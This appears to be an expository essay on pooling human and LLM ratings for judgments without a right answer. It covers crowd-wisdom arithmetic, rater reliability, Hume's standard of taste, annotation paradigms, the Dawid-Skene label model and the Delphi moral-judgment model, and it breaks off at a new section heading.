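# Does Pooling More Raters Help When Judgments Have No Right Answer?

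## What averaging many judgments does, with and without a right answer

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of a pooled judgment to be closer to the truth than a typical individual judgment. The usual explanation is that each person's estimate contains some error, and because the errors go in different directions, they cancel when the estimates are averaged. This requires a true value that some estimates exceed and others fall short of.

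Many of the judgments that people now collect in bulk have no obvious right answer. AI companies pay people to say which of two chatbot replies is better, whether a joke is offensive or whether an action is morally acceptable, and then train and test models on the answers. A rater is a person who gives such a judgment, and an item is the thing they judge. Pooling means combining several raters' judgments of one item into a single result, by a mean, a majority vote or a statistical model. Ground truth is a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the raters say.

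Developers mostly pool ratings of jokes and replies the way one would pool guesses about a weight, but people disagree about what the pooled number measures. Some treat the consensus as the standard because no other exists. Others think the spread of opinion is the real finding, and that averaging discards it. The pooled number might also be an imperfect guide to what a particular person would like, or a vote, which settles a question without measuring anything. The arithmetic is the same on every view, and it is easiest to see when the right answer is known.

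### An ox and a jury

In 1906 visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what a fat ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed, with prizes for the best guesses. The statistician Francis Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, borrowed the cards, threw out thirteen that were defective or illegible, and sorted the other 787. He reported that the median, or middle guess, was 1207 lb and the ox weighed 1198 lb, an error of less than one percent. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and corrected the median to 1208 lb and the weight to 1197 lb. The mean, which Galton gave only after a reader asked for it, was also 1197 lb, so it matched the true weight to the nearest pound.

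The individual guesses were much less accurate than their average, with a standard deviation of about 62 lb. If 787 people guess independently, with that much scatter and no shared bias, their average will typically miss by about 2 lb, so the result is roughly what theory predicts for such a crowd. One competition can't show that crowds in general have no shared bias.

Galton thought the average competitor was probably as well fitted to judge the ox's weight as the average voter is to judge most political issues. The comparison is weaker than it looks, even if voters know as much about politics as butchers know about oxen. The guesses could be checked by weighing the ox, but nobody has found an equivalent measure for much of what voters decide, and there may not be one.

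The Marquis de Condorcet had worked out a yes-or-no version of the effect in 1785. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that voters are each right with the same probability $p$ above one half, independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. With $p = 0.6$, the majority is right about 75% of the time when there are 11 voters and about 98% when there are 101. This happens because the share of correct votes tends to get closer to 0.6, which is more than half, as the number of voters grows. With $p = 0.4$, the share tends towards 0.4 instead, and the majority of 101 voters is right only about 2% of the time.

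The theorem's weak premise is that jurors vote independently. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats such common causes as normal in real votes. If the witness lies convincingly, a thousand jurors will all be misled. In a more realistic version of the theorem, adding jurors still helps, but only up to a limit. As the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the probability that the shared evidence points to the right answer, plus half the probability that it points to neither answer.

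Suppose 60% of a population find a joke offensive, 40% do not, and there is no further fact about whether it is. The majority of a randomly drawn panel will call it offensive about 75% of the time with 11 people and 98% of the time with 101. Condorcet's formula gives the same numbers when there is a right answer, but here the 98% is the chance that the panel's majority agrees with the population's majority. A larger panel estimates the share of people who are not offended more precisely, but it does not cancel any errors.

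### Error and spread

For numerical judgments there is an exact identity behind all this. Let $x_1, \dots, x_K$ be the judgments of $K$ raters, $\bar{x}$ their average and $t$ the truth. Then

$$(\bar{x}-t)^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(x_i-t)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(x_i-\bar{x})^2 .$$

The squared error of the average equals the mean squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their judgments. This follows from writing each error $x_i - t$ as $(x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - t)$, squaring, and averaging over raters. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero. For the ox, the variance and the mean individual squared error are both about 3,831 square pounds ($61.9^2$), so the squared error of the average is zero.

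Social scientists know the identity as Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem. In machine learning, it goes back to Krogh and Vedelsby's *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), which used it for averages of neural networks. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies it to teams of AI models that forecast yes-or-no events.

As *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses, the identity guarantees only that the group's squared error never exceeds the average individual squared error. The minus sign before the spread does not mean that a crowd with more spread makes smaller errors. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) points out that the formula is Pythagoras' theorem in another form, and that spread cannot grow without limit while individual error stays fixed, because the average individual error is always at least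 as large as the spread. Krogh and Vedelsby wanted their networks to disagree, but on the condition that no single network got worse. Their advice is sound with that condition, but without it would imply that a crowd could improve by recruiting people who guess at random.

When there is no $t$, only the spread can be computed, because the identity's other two terms contain $t$. Krogh and Vedelsby found it convenient that the spread depends only on the judgments, because they could estimate it on examples whose correct answers they did not have, though those answers existed. Suppose Galton's ox had weighed 1297 lb and the same 787 people had handed in the same cards. The spread would still be 3,831, but the squared error of the average would be 10,000 and the mean squared individual error 13,831. The cards alone therefore cannot distinguish this crowd from the real one, whose average was exactly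 right.

When a question has a right answer, people who disagree cannot all be right, so a large spread in their judgments means that some of them have made large errors. But if one person gives a painting 2 out of 7 and another gives it 6, we can conclude that at least one of them is mistaken only if the painting has a true grade.

Formal definitions of crowd wisdom also depend on a right answer. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its judgments of some criterion value has a smaller expected squared error than the judgment of a member picked at random. This is a forgiving standard. Reanalysing an experiment on sports betting, they found a crowd that beat its own members even though those members were biased and the crowd's average was not especially accurate. Without a criterion value, there is no error to calculate,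 so the definition can't be used to classify a crowd as wise or unwise.

### Four situations that look alike in the data

Suppose 60 of 100 raters answer yes to a question and 40 answer no. Different situations can produce that split, and discussions of rating data often fail to distinguish between them.

Sometimes a right answer exists but nobody has measured it. The ox's weight was unknown until the ox was butchered, and the average global temperature in 2100 is unknown now. Some truths are never established, as when the total evidence in a criminal case is inconclusive. The pooled answer still has an error, even though no one can compute it, and adding raters shrinks whatever part of that error they do not share. People who build tests for AI systems often assume that they are in this situation. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos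 and colleagues, 2024) examines tests that score a system against a single "ground truth" made up of human labels, which may themselves be noisy.

The question may also be ambiguous. Asked which of two chatbot replies is better, some raters will pick the more accurate one and others the one that is nicer to read. Each of those questions could have a right answer, but the majority answer will reflect whichever question more raters had in mind. Adding raters would measure that mixture more precisely without making it more meaningful. Rewording the question would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that in politics, this ambiguity is often a bigger problem than any absence of facts. Voters choosing a president, for example, may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences.

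In *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, participants rated the beauty of images and, in a separate task, how elliptical some ellipses were. The ellipse ratings can be checked against each ellipse's aspect ratio, but a beauty rating concerns how the image relates to the person looking at it. Such a judgment may express a liking and be neither correct nor incorrect. It may also be correct or incorrect for one person only, since someone can be wrong about whether they will enjoy a film. On that second reading, each rater has a separate truth, and adding a rater changes any collective truth built from them.

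A jury theorem for grading a painting as beautiful, neutral or ugly assumes, rather than proves, that the painting has a true grade. Given that assumption, if the raters grade independently, have the same probability of giving each grade and are not too biased, the median grade becomes almost certain to be correct as the panel grows.

That leaves matters of value, such as whether an act is morally acceptable. Philosophers dispute whether such questions have correct answers and what would make those answers correct. A jury theorem requires the correct answer to be settled before the vote, but not to be independent of all human opinion. A constructivist, who thinks that a society makes its own moral facts, can therefore use the theorem if the society made those facts before the vote. Unlike two people who disagree about coriander, who can eat different dinners, two people who disagree about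 whether an act is wrong usually each think the other is mistaken, and one rule may have to cover them both.

The sixty-forty count is the same in every case, so telling the cases apart takes more information, such as a reading from an instrument, answers to a reworded question, or a second round of judgments from the same raters.

### What a rating consists of

Researchers who study taste usually write a rating as a sum:

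$$\text{rating} = \text{item's shared value} + \text{rater's leniency} + \text{private taste for that item} + \text{occasion noise}.$$

The shared value is the average rating that the whole population of raters would give the item. Leniency is a rater's habit of scoring everything high or low. If one person gives three pictures 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 5, 6 and 7, they differ in leniency but agree on how the pictures compare. Private taste is a rater's stable liking for this item beyond what the shared value and the rater's leniency predict. Occasion noise is whatever changes in a rater's score when they see the same item again.

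*Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* divides the variance of ratings into shared and idiosyncratic parts, but warns that a rater who gives high scores may really like everything more or may just use the scale differently. Private taste can be separated from occasion noise only if raters judge the same item more than once, as in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations*.

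The equation holds whether or not there is a right answer, because the shared value is an average by definition. Averaging more raters gradually removes leniency, private taste and occasion noise, leaving the shared value. If there is a right answer, the shared value is that answer plus any bias the raters have in common, which averaging does not reduce. If there is no right answer, the shared value is what people think on average. The equation is useful in both cases, but it can mislead because it treats a butcher's habit of overestimating lean oxen, which is an error, the same way as a person's love of fog in photographs, which it would be odd to call an error.

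Pooled ratings can estimate the population average or the rating distribution, which is the share of raters who would give each possible answer. The choice matters because a picture that everyone rates 4 out of 7 has the same average as a picture that half the population rates 1 and the other half rates 7. More raters make both estimates more precise. For example, if half the population likes a picture, the estimated share has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with 10 raters and 5 points with 100. However, adding raters does not make the distribution itself narrower.

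The remaining possible target is one person's own judgment, such as whether a particular reader will like a reply. *The wisdom of crowds in matters of taste*, by Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, models this case. In the model, the value of asking a crowd depends partly on how similar its preferences are to those of the person asking. Adding raters helps here only up to a point.

### One panel, two very different scores

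Suppose that any two raters' scores correlate at $r = 0.40$ across a set of items. We can ignore leniency, because adding a constant to all of one rater's scores does not change the correlation. If the remaining variance of a single rater's scores is set to 1, then 0.40 of it comes from shared value, because shared value is all that two raters have in common. The other 0.60 comes from private taste and occasion noise together.

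Average $K$ raters. The shared part keeps its variance of 0.40, and the rest falls to $0.60/K$. The reliability of the mean is the correlation between this average and the average of another $K$ raters from the same population, which equals the shared part as a fraction of the total:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/K} = \frac{Kr}{1+(K-1)r}.$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910 for predicting how much more reliable a test becomes when it gets longer. The correlation between the same average and the ratings of one new person is

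$$\frac{r\sqrt{K}}{\sqrt{1+(K-1)r}},$$

and as $K$ grows it approaches $\sqrt{r}$, here 0.632, without ever passing it.

| Raters in the panel | Correlation with another panel's average | Correlation with one new person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.985 | 0.63 |
| no limit | 1 | 0.632 |

Averaging the ratings of a large panel cancels out private tastes and passing moods and leaves the value the raters share, so the averages of two large panels agree almost perfectly. A new person's ratings still contain all of their private taste and that day's noise, and adding raters to the panel reduces neither. Even the exact shared value of every item would account for only 40% of the variance in that person's ratings. Going from 10 raters to 100 raises the correlation between the panel's average and the new person's ratings from 0.59 to 0.63.

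Aesthetics researchers measure this second correlation directly. *From Visual Perception to Aesthetic Appeal* describes the "mean-minus-one" method, which correlates each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* lists typical values of 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for natural landscapes and 0.31 for artworks. For a large panel, squaring the value gives roughly the correlation between two raters, so the worked example is close to the landscape case.

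An average can therefore be very stable even when raters disagree a great deal. Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, told 757 people that there were no right or wrong answers, then had them rate how much beauty they felt from photographs. The men's average rating for each image correlated with the women's at 0.94, but in follow-up measurements personal taste contributed three times as much as shared taste. Someone who saw only the correlation might well conclude that beauty is nearly an objective property of photographs.

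The same caution applies when the raters are machines. Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, had 32 LLM judges (language models that rate outputs in place of people), each with its own persona, talk to a chatbot and score it on 15 tasks. In one of their two set-ups, the reliability was 0.29 for a single judge, 0.77 for eight and 0.93 for all 32. These figures match the Spearman–Brown formula almost exactly, but they don't test it, because the reported statistic has the formula built in. A reliability of 0.93 means that another 32 judges of the same kind would score the tasks in much the same way. All the personas in that set-up ran on one underlying model, so any bias of that model would be part of the shared value, and averaging would not reduce it. To examine whether the scores were any good, which reliability does not show, Jung and Na compared them with the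 scores of 43 human raters.

The correlation of 0.40 doesn't show how the other 0.60 divides between private taste and occasion noise. If all of it were noise, the large panel's average would match each person's settled opinion, and only the noise in a person's answers would keep their correlation with that average down at 0.632. If instead, for illustration, 0.40 were private taste and 0.20 were noise, a person's ratings today would correlate at 0.80 with their own ratings of the same items next month, since shared value and private taste both carry over. Asking that person once would then predict their ratings next month better than averaging the ratings of a million other people.

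## The view that the group's consensus is the standard

People who treat consensus as the standard think a judgment of taste is mistaken if suitable judges would together reject it. They can deny that the average of a million strangers' ratings measures little besides popularity, even if a person's own past ratings predict their next ones better than that average does. Much of their case depends on who counts as a suitable judge.

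### Hume's qualified judges

The classic statement of this view is the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume argues against the idea that a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself and so can't be wrong, which would mean that a thousand people could have a thousand different feelings about one poem and all be right. He grants that beauty is not a quality in objects, but thinks nobody really believes that all tastes are equal when the objects differ greatly in merit. Rating the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal would sound as absurd as claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

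Hume's explanation is that human minds are similar enough for certain qualities to please nearly everyone, so when such a quality fails to please somebody, the fault often lies in that person. A man with a fever, for example, doesn't trust his palate. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a taste of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

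A majority vote at that tasting would probably have found nothing wrong with the wine. Each of the two men noticed what the other missed, so together they described the wine better than either did alone, a benefit that averaging doesn't provide. Hume's standard is therefore the "joint verdict" of a few people with good sense, fine perception, practice, wide comparison and no prejudice. He thought such people rare, and would presumably have given little weight to the mean score of 10,000 randomly chosen readers.

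Hume's opponents have long complained that his account is circular, because good art is what good critics approve of, and good critics are those who approve of good art. Hume answers that whether someone has practice or good sense is a question of fact, which people can investigate without first settling which poems are good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, this avoids the circle but starts a regress, because somebody still has to judge whether a critic's perception is fine enough or their comparisons are the right ones. Hume's answer works well for practice, which can be counted in hours, but less well for delicacy of perception.

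Hume also conceded that some differences of taste are blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and there is no standard for deciding between them. Scholars still disagree about whether Hume expected fully qualified critics to reach the same verdict. Scores alone can't distinguish a rater who differs blamelessly from one who lacks practice, and Hume's only way to do so is to examine the rater.

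### Creativity as whatever judges agree on

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile turned a version of this idea into a laboratory procedure, the consensual assessment technique. It defines a product as creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011) argue in *Consensual Assessment* that nobody may ever be able to state objective criteria for creativity, but that people who know a field can recognise it. The main alternative was the paper-and-pencil creativity test. Psychologists had validated many of the leading tests against one another, and often scored them by the designer's own idea of creativity.

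In a typical study, participants get cardboard, glue, coloured paper and about fifteen minutes to make a collage that makes them feel silly. Ten or so artists then rate the collages for creativity. The judges must be familiar with this kind of work, but they get no training or definition of creativity, and they don't confer. Each judge sees the collages in a different random order and rates them against one another, because they would all score close to zero if compared with a Matisse. If the task is new, the judges also rate technical skill, so that the experimenter can check whether their creativity ratings measure something different. The experimenter then uses the Spearman–Brown formula to calculate the reliability of the mean creativity rating. If it reaches about 0.70, each collage's mean rating becomes its creativity score.

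Hennessey and colleagues hold that reliability in this procedure is equivalent to validity by definition, so if appropriate judges independently agree that something is highly creative, then it is. Their position is consistent, because it holds that there is no fact beyond the agreement for the judges to miss. The procedure can still fail if the judges disagree. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five expert judges rated students' haiku and agreed so poorly (an agreement coefficient below 0.20) that the researchers dropped the ratings.

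The 0.70 threshold is much weaker than it looks, though, because reliability rises with the number of judges. Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for the correlation $r$ between two single judges gives

$$r = \frac{0.7}{0.3K + 0.7},$$

which is 0.19 for ten judges and 0.02 for a hundred. A researcher whose judges barely agree can therefore reach the threshold by hiring more of them.

### Noise that nobody can check

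Another defence of averaging doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein study unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same, as when two judges give different sentences for the same crime. They defend averaging with the same arithmetic that applies to Galton's ox. Pooling judgments reduces the noise but doesn't reduce any shared bias, whatever the true value $t$ is. So a court can expect a smaller error from the average of five judges' proposed sentences than from one judge's, even if it will never learn the correct sentence.

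The argument allows $t$ to be unknown, but $t$ has to exist. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein are fairly explicit about this. Character Lab's *Judgment Endnotes* summarises their definition of a matter of judgment as one where nobody knows the correct answer, but people can reasonably expect that there is one and that qualified judges will disagree only within limits. This excludes matters of opinion, but the border is vague because their book calls the acceptable amount of disagreement "itself a judgment call" (quoted in C2C Digital Magazine, 2023). Anyone who applies the argument to offensive jokes has to believe already that a joke has a correct level of offensiveness.

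Fairness is a reason to pool raters that doesn't depend on $t$. Suppose a platform removes one person's joke and keeps an identical joke by someone else because different moderators happened to see them. That is unfair even if nothing makes either decision correct, and a panel would do it less often than a single moderator. But a rule to remove every joke, or to keep every joke, would be even more consistent. So fairness is a reason to have one standard, but that standard need not be the majority's opinion.

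Moral judgments do seem to have a shared component that a panel can find. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) reviews studies in which thousands of people rated personal injury cases from "completely acceptable" to "absolutely outrageous". The researchers combined individual answers into simulated juries and found that the median of one group of six or twelve predicted the medians of other groups well, even when the groups differed in income, race, age or education. The punitive damages that the same people chose in dollars varied wildly. Sunstein attributes this to the dollar scale, which has no upper limit and no reference point, so each person has to invent one. The agreement on outrage comes partly from taking medians, which agree with each other much better than individuals do. But the dollar awards were also pooled into medians and remained noisy, so pooling can't be the whole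 explanation.

These juries never met. When about 3,000 people did deliberate in groups of six, groups that leaned towards severity became more severe than the middle of their members' initial opinions, and groups that leaned towards leniency became more lenient. In a case about a defective yacht, the median individual award was \$450,000 and the median jury award was \$1,000,000. In 27% of cases the jury awarded at least as much as its most generous member had wanted beforehand. If consensus is the standard, it therefore matters whether people reach it by discussion, which Amabile's procedure forbids, or a researcher calculates it from separate answers.

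### Writing the standard down

A developer who wants one standard can also write it before rating begins. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels for language data. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own opinions, while in prescriptive labelling they apply one belief set out in the developer's guidelines. Social media companies need prescriptive labels because they moderate by a published policy and want models that follow it.

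To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 raters into three groups and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| What the 20 raters in each group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
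| A question about whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that telling raters that criteria existed and giving them a brief definition did not improve agreement. These raters disagreed about much the same posts as the people who gave personal opinions, so they were probably giving personal opinions too. Many datasets are made with about that much instruction.

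When raters have full guidelines, ground truth exists again, because a label is correct if it follows the rule. If raters disagree, a rater has made a mistake or the rule is unclear. Pooling also reduces error, as it does when people guess an ox's weight. If each rater independently misapplies a clear rule to 10% of posts, the majority of three will be wrong on about 3%. This seems to me the strongest form of the consensus view, because the standard is written down and doesn't have to be inferred from people's reactions.

 

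High agreement doesn't show that the rule is good. Guidelines that classed every post containing the letter Q as hateful would produce a kappa close to 1. Somebody has to choose which belief to write into the guidelines, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this choice can shut out minority views. Even legal definitions of hate speech leave gaps, which raters fill with their own judgment. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't record which guideline they applied to which item. Someone who inherits the dataset then can't tell whether a label came from a guideline or from the rater's own judgment.

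### Testing for a single answer key

When a group has no written rule, a researcher may want to know whether its members share one standard. The anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder proposed a test in *Culture as Consensus* (1986), the founding paper of cultural consensus theory. Their model assumes that everyone in the group shares one answer key and that people answer independently. Person $i$'s competence, $D_i$, is the fraction of the answers they know, and they guess the rest.

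On true-or-false questions, two people give the same answer whenever both know it, and half the time otherwise. The proportion of matching answers is therefore

$$M_{ij} = D_iD_j + \frac{1-D_iD_j}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2M_{ij}-1 = D_iD_j.$$

Researchers can compute the left side of the second equation, agreement corrected for guessing, without an answer key. Suppose three people have corrected agreements of 0.40 (Ann and Bob), 0.32 (Ann and Cy) and 0.20 (Bob and Cy). Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of Ann's competence, 0.64, so Ann knows 80% of the answers. Bob knows 50% and Cy 40%. The researcher then estimates the key by a vote that weights each person's answer by $\log\frac{1+D_i}{1-D_i}$, so Ann's vote counts twice as much as Bob's.

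With more people, the equations may not all fit, so the model can be tested. If there is one answer key, a single factor should account for nearly all the agreement in the group. By convention, the first eigenvalue of the agreement matrix, which measures how much that factor accounts for, should be at least three times the second, and nobody's competence should be negative. In the 1986 paper, women in Guatemala shared a key for which diseases are contagious, but not for which call for hot or cold remedies, although ethnographers had often described the hot–cold system as a shared belief.

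An answer key that passes represents the group's shared answers, which may not be true. The model also doesn't account for private taste. It gives someone who understands the group's view but disagrees with it the same low competence score as someone who guesses.

### Three dissenters who become evidence for the majority

People who build AI datasets more often use a method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 for combining doctors' assessments of patients. Each item has one true class. Each rater $r$ has a table of probabilities $\pi^{(r)}_{kl}$, the chance of answering $l$ when the truth is $k$. Nobody knows the classes or the tables, so the algorithm estimates each from the other:

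1. Start with vote shares. If 7 of 10 raters choose class 1, give the item a probability of 0.7 of belonging to class 1.
2. Treating those probabilities as correct, estimate how common each class is ($p_k$) and fill in each rater's table. If $T_{ik}$ is the current probability that item $i$ is in class $k$, then $\pi^{(r)}_{kl}$ is the sum of $T_{ik}$ over the items where rater $r$ answered $l$, divided by the sum of $T_{ik}$ over all the items they rated.
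3. Recalculate each item's probabilities from the tables: $T_{ik}$ is proportional to $p_k$ times the product of every rater's probability of giving the answer they gave if the truth were $k$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This works well when raters differ in skill. The method gives more weight to a careful doctor's ratings and less to a careless one's, and it corrects for a doctor's tendency to confuse two particular grades.

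Suppose ten raters compare pairs of chatbot replies, one short and one detailed, and say whether the left or right reply is better. Seven always prefer the short reply and three always prefer the detailed one. The short reply is on the left in half the pairs.

Take a pair with the short reply on the left. Step 1 gives "left is better" a probability of 0.7. In step 2, the seven come out as right 70% of the time and the three as right 30% of the time. In step 3, a rater who is right only 30% of the time and votes "right" is evidence for "left". If left is better, each of the seven had a 0.7 chance of voting as they did, and so did each of the three. If right is better, all ten had a 0.3 chance. The odds in favour of left are

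$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{10} \approx 4{,}784 \text{ to } 1,$$

a probability of 99.98% after a single pass. If the algorithm had counted all ten as ordinary raters who are right 70% of the time, the three would have cancelled three of the seven, leaving odds of about 30 to 1, or 97%. Instead their dissent makes the majority's answer look more certain. A second pass raises the odds above $10^{36}$ to 1.

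The raters don't have to be perfectly consistent. If everyone follows their own preference 90% of the time and the tables settle at 90% and 10%, a pair where one rater goes against their usual preference still gets odds of $9^8$, or about 43 million to 1.

The inversion makes sense for a factual question, because a rater who is reliably wrong is as informative as one who is reliably right, once the error is known. But these three raters have made no mistake, and nothing in the data favours the seven. If step 1 had started from the three raters' answers, the algorithm would have labelled the seven as reliably wrong, and the model would have fitted the data equally well. The majority's answer wins because the procedure starts from the majority's votes. The 99.98% supports only the conclusion that this pair belongs with the others that have the short reply on the left.

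Cultural consensus theory's eigenvalue check would also miss the problem, because a single factor perfectly explains corrected agreement of +1 within each camp and −1 between them. The check for negative competence would catch it, since all three dissenters score −1. Someone using Dawid and Skene's method can catch it by reading the raters' tables before trusting the labels. A careless rater choosing between two options is right about half the time, so a rater who is right 2% of the time has almost certainly either misread the instructions or wants something else. Forcing every rater's accuracy to be at least 50% stops the inversion, but the method then treats the three dissenters as guessing at random and gives their votes no weight.

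### Poets, students and wine critics

If consensus sets the standard, two groups that each have a consensus can set different standards. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) had ten published poets and 106 college students rate the creativity of 205 very short science-fiction poems, which other students had written in ten minutes. The students' average rating was more reliable (0.94) than the poets' (0.83), and both were well above Amabile's threshold.

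The students' lead comes entirely from there being more of them. For panels of ten, Kaufman and colleagues put the reliability at 0.80 for poets and 0.58 for students, which implies that two poets' ratings correlate at about 0.3 and two students' at about 0.12. More importantly, the poets' averages and the students' averages correlated at only 0.22. If both panels had been measuring the same thing, their reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.94 would have produced a correlation of about 0.88 ($\sqrt{0.83 \times 0.94}$). So the students had a weak shared standard of their own, and were not just poor at detecting what the poets detected.

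Kaufman and colleagues think the poets have the better claim to judge creativity in poetry, but they don't dismiss the students. For example, a studio that wants to predict ticket sales might do better to ask moviegoers than the Academy. Kaufman and colleagues also doubt that prize-winning poets are the best judges of beginners' work, and suggest that creative writing teachers might be better. Amabile's group has relaxed its requirements over the years, from "experts" to people familiar with the field. Lay raters can also learn an expert standard quickly, at least for drawings. Hennessey and colleagues describe a study by Dollinger and Shafran in which nonexperts first looked at 16 drawings along with experts' scores. Their ratings of new drawings then correlated with the experts' at 0.91. This method is prescriptive labelling that uses examples instead of rules, and it breaks the technique's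 ban on training judges.

How far experts and lay readers disagree about AI writing depends on what they are reading, so a developer's choice between the two groups matters more for some passages than for others. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with graduate training and three AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 expert and lay readers compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from prompts, experts strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for AI on quality, while lay readers' preferences were mixed. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, experts preferred the AI passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 on quality and 8.16 on fidelity to the author's style, and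 lay readers also shifted toward the AI passages.

Expert judgment can also serve as a training target. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu used professional writers' edits to train models to predict writing-quality preferences, and reached 74% accuracy on a benchmark where most general-purpose language models did little better than chance. Experienced writers then preferred the trained model's selections 66% of the time. Those writers evidently share some preferences that a model can learn, but this doesn't show that other readers should share them.

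Defenders of experts often point out that experts agree with each other more than other people do, which would make sense if they perceived something that others miss. The evidence is mixed. *A recommender-network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (Analytis, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 professional critics with 120 amateurs on Bordeaux wines. Two critics' ratings correlated at 0.60 on average, and two amateurs' at 0.27. By contrast, *Warm, lively, rough?* (Specker, Forster and colleagues, 2020) found that 50 art history students agreed no more consistently about abstract artworks than 50 psychology students. Private taste made up 81% of the stable variation in the art history students' liking for whole artworks and 91% in the psychology students', but the method provides no way to test whether this difference is significant. Art history students may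 also be too junior to count as Hume's critics.

The wine critics knew which wines they were tasting, so their agreement may partly reflect the wines' reputations. Earlier studies of experts in blind tastings, which Analytis and colleagues cite, found correlations of only 0.2 to 0.5.

Still, the critics agreed with amateurs (0.36) more than amateurs agreed with each other (0.27), which is hard to explain if critics simply follow a standard of their own. If both groups shared one standard and the amateurs applied it less consistently, critics and amateurs should correlate at about $\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.27} = 0.40$, close to the actual figure. This evidence suggests that wine critics judge by the same standard as their readers but more consistently, so Hume's case for listening to them is fairly good. The poets and students seem more like two cultures with different standards, and agreement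 among the poets can't show which standard to use.

### A consensus about right and wrong

The best-known attempt to build a moral standard out of pooled judgments is Delphi, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Jiang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations (*Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms*, 2021). A user typed in an action and got back a short verdict. Helping a friend was good, for example, but helping a friend spread fake news was not. Human raters endorsed 92.1% of Delphi's answers, against 52.3% for GPT-3 without special training. Jiang and colleagues call this figure accuracy, but it measures agreement with American crowd workers.

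After the institute put a demo online in October 2021, users quickly found that small changes in wording could reverse a verdict. For instance, Delphi produced output approving of genocide if it made everybody happy. No panel of raters had endorsed that, so the example is stronger evidence against the model's extrapolation than against consensus as a standard.

Talat and colleagues (2021) raised an objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that would apply even to a perfect predictor. The training data describe what some people thought about some actions, but a system that responds to a new case with "it's wrong" is issuing a moral verdict, whatever its builders intended. Getting from the description to the verdict requires assuming that what most raters consider wrong is wrong, and no number of ratings can establish that.

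Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype for describing people's judgments and that nobody should use it for moral advice. In the 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* version of the paper, they describe Delphi as predicting the moral judgments of US participants, and they acknowledge its limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. They argue that what such systems can learn about morality is worth studying because millions of people already rely on AI when making decisions. They also test combining Delphi's predictions with explicit moral principles. They draw on John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to build ethics up from the judgments that people actually make.

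Rawls's proposal is closer to Hume than to Delphi, however. Rawls starts with the considered judgments of competent judges, who are informed, reasonable and sympathetic and have nothing to gain from the outcome, and then looks for principles that account for those judgments. Delphi learned mostly from crowd workers and internet users whom nobody had screened for these qualities. It is defensible as a forecast of what American crowd workers would say. Using it as a standard of right action would require an argument that these were the right judges. Its developers don't offer that argument and, by their own account, don't need it.

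## The view that the spread of judgments is what should be measured

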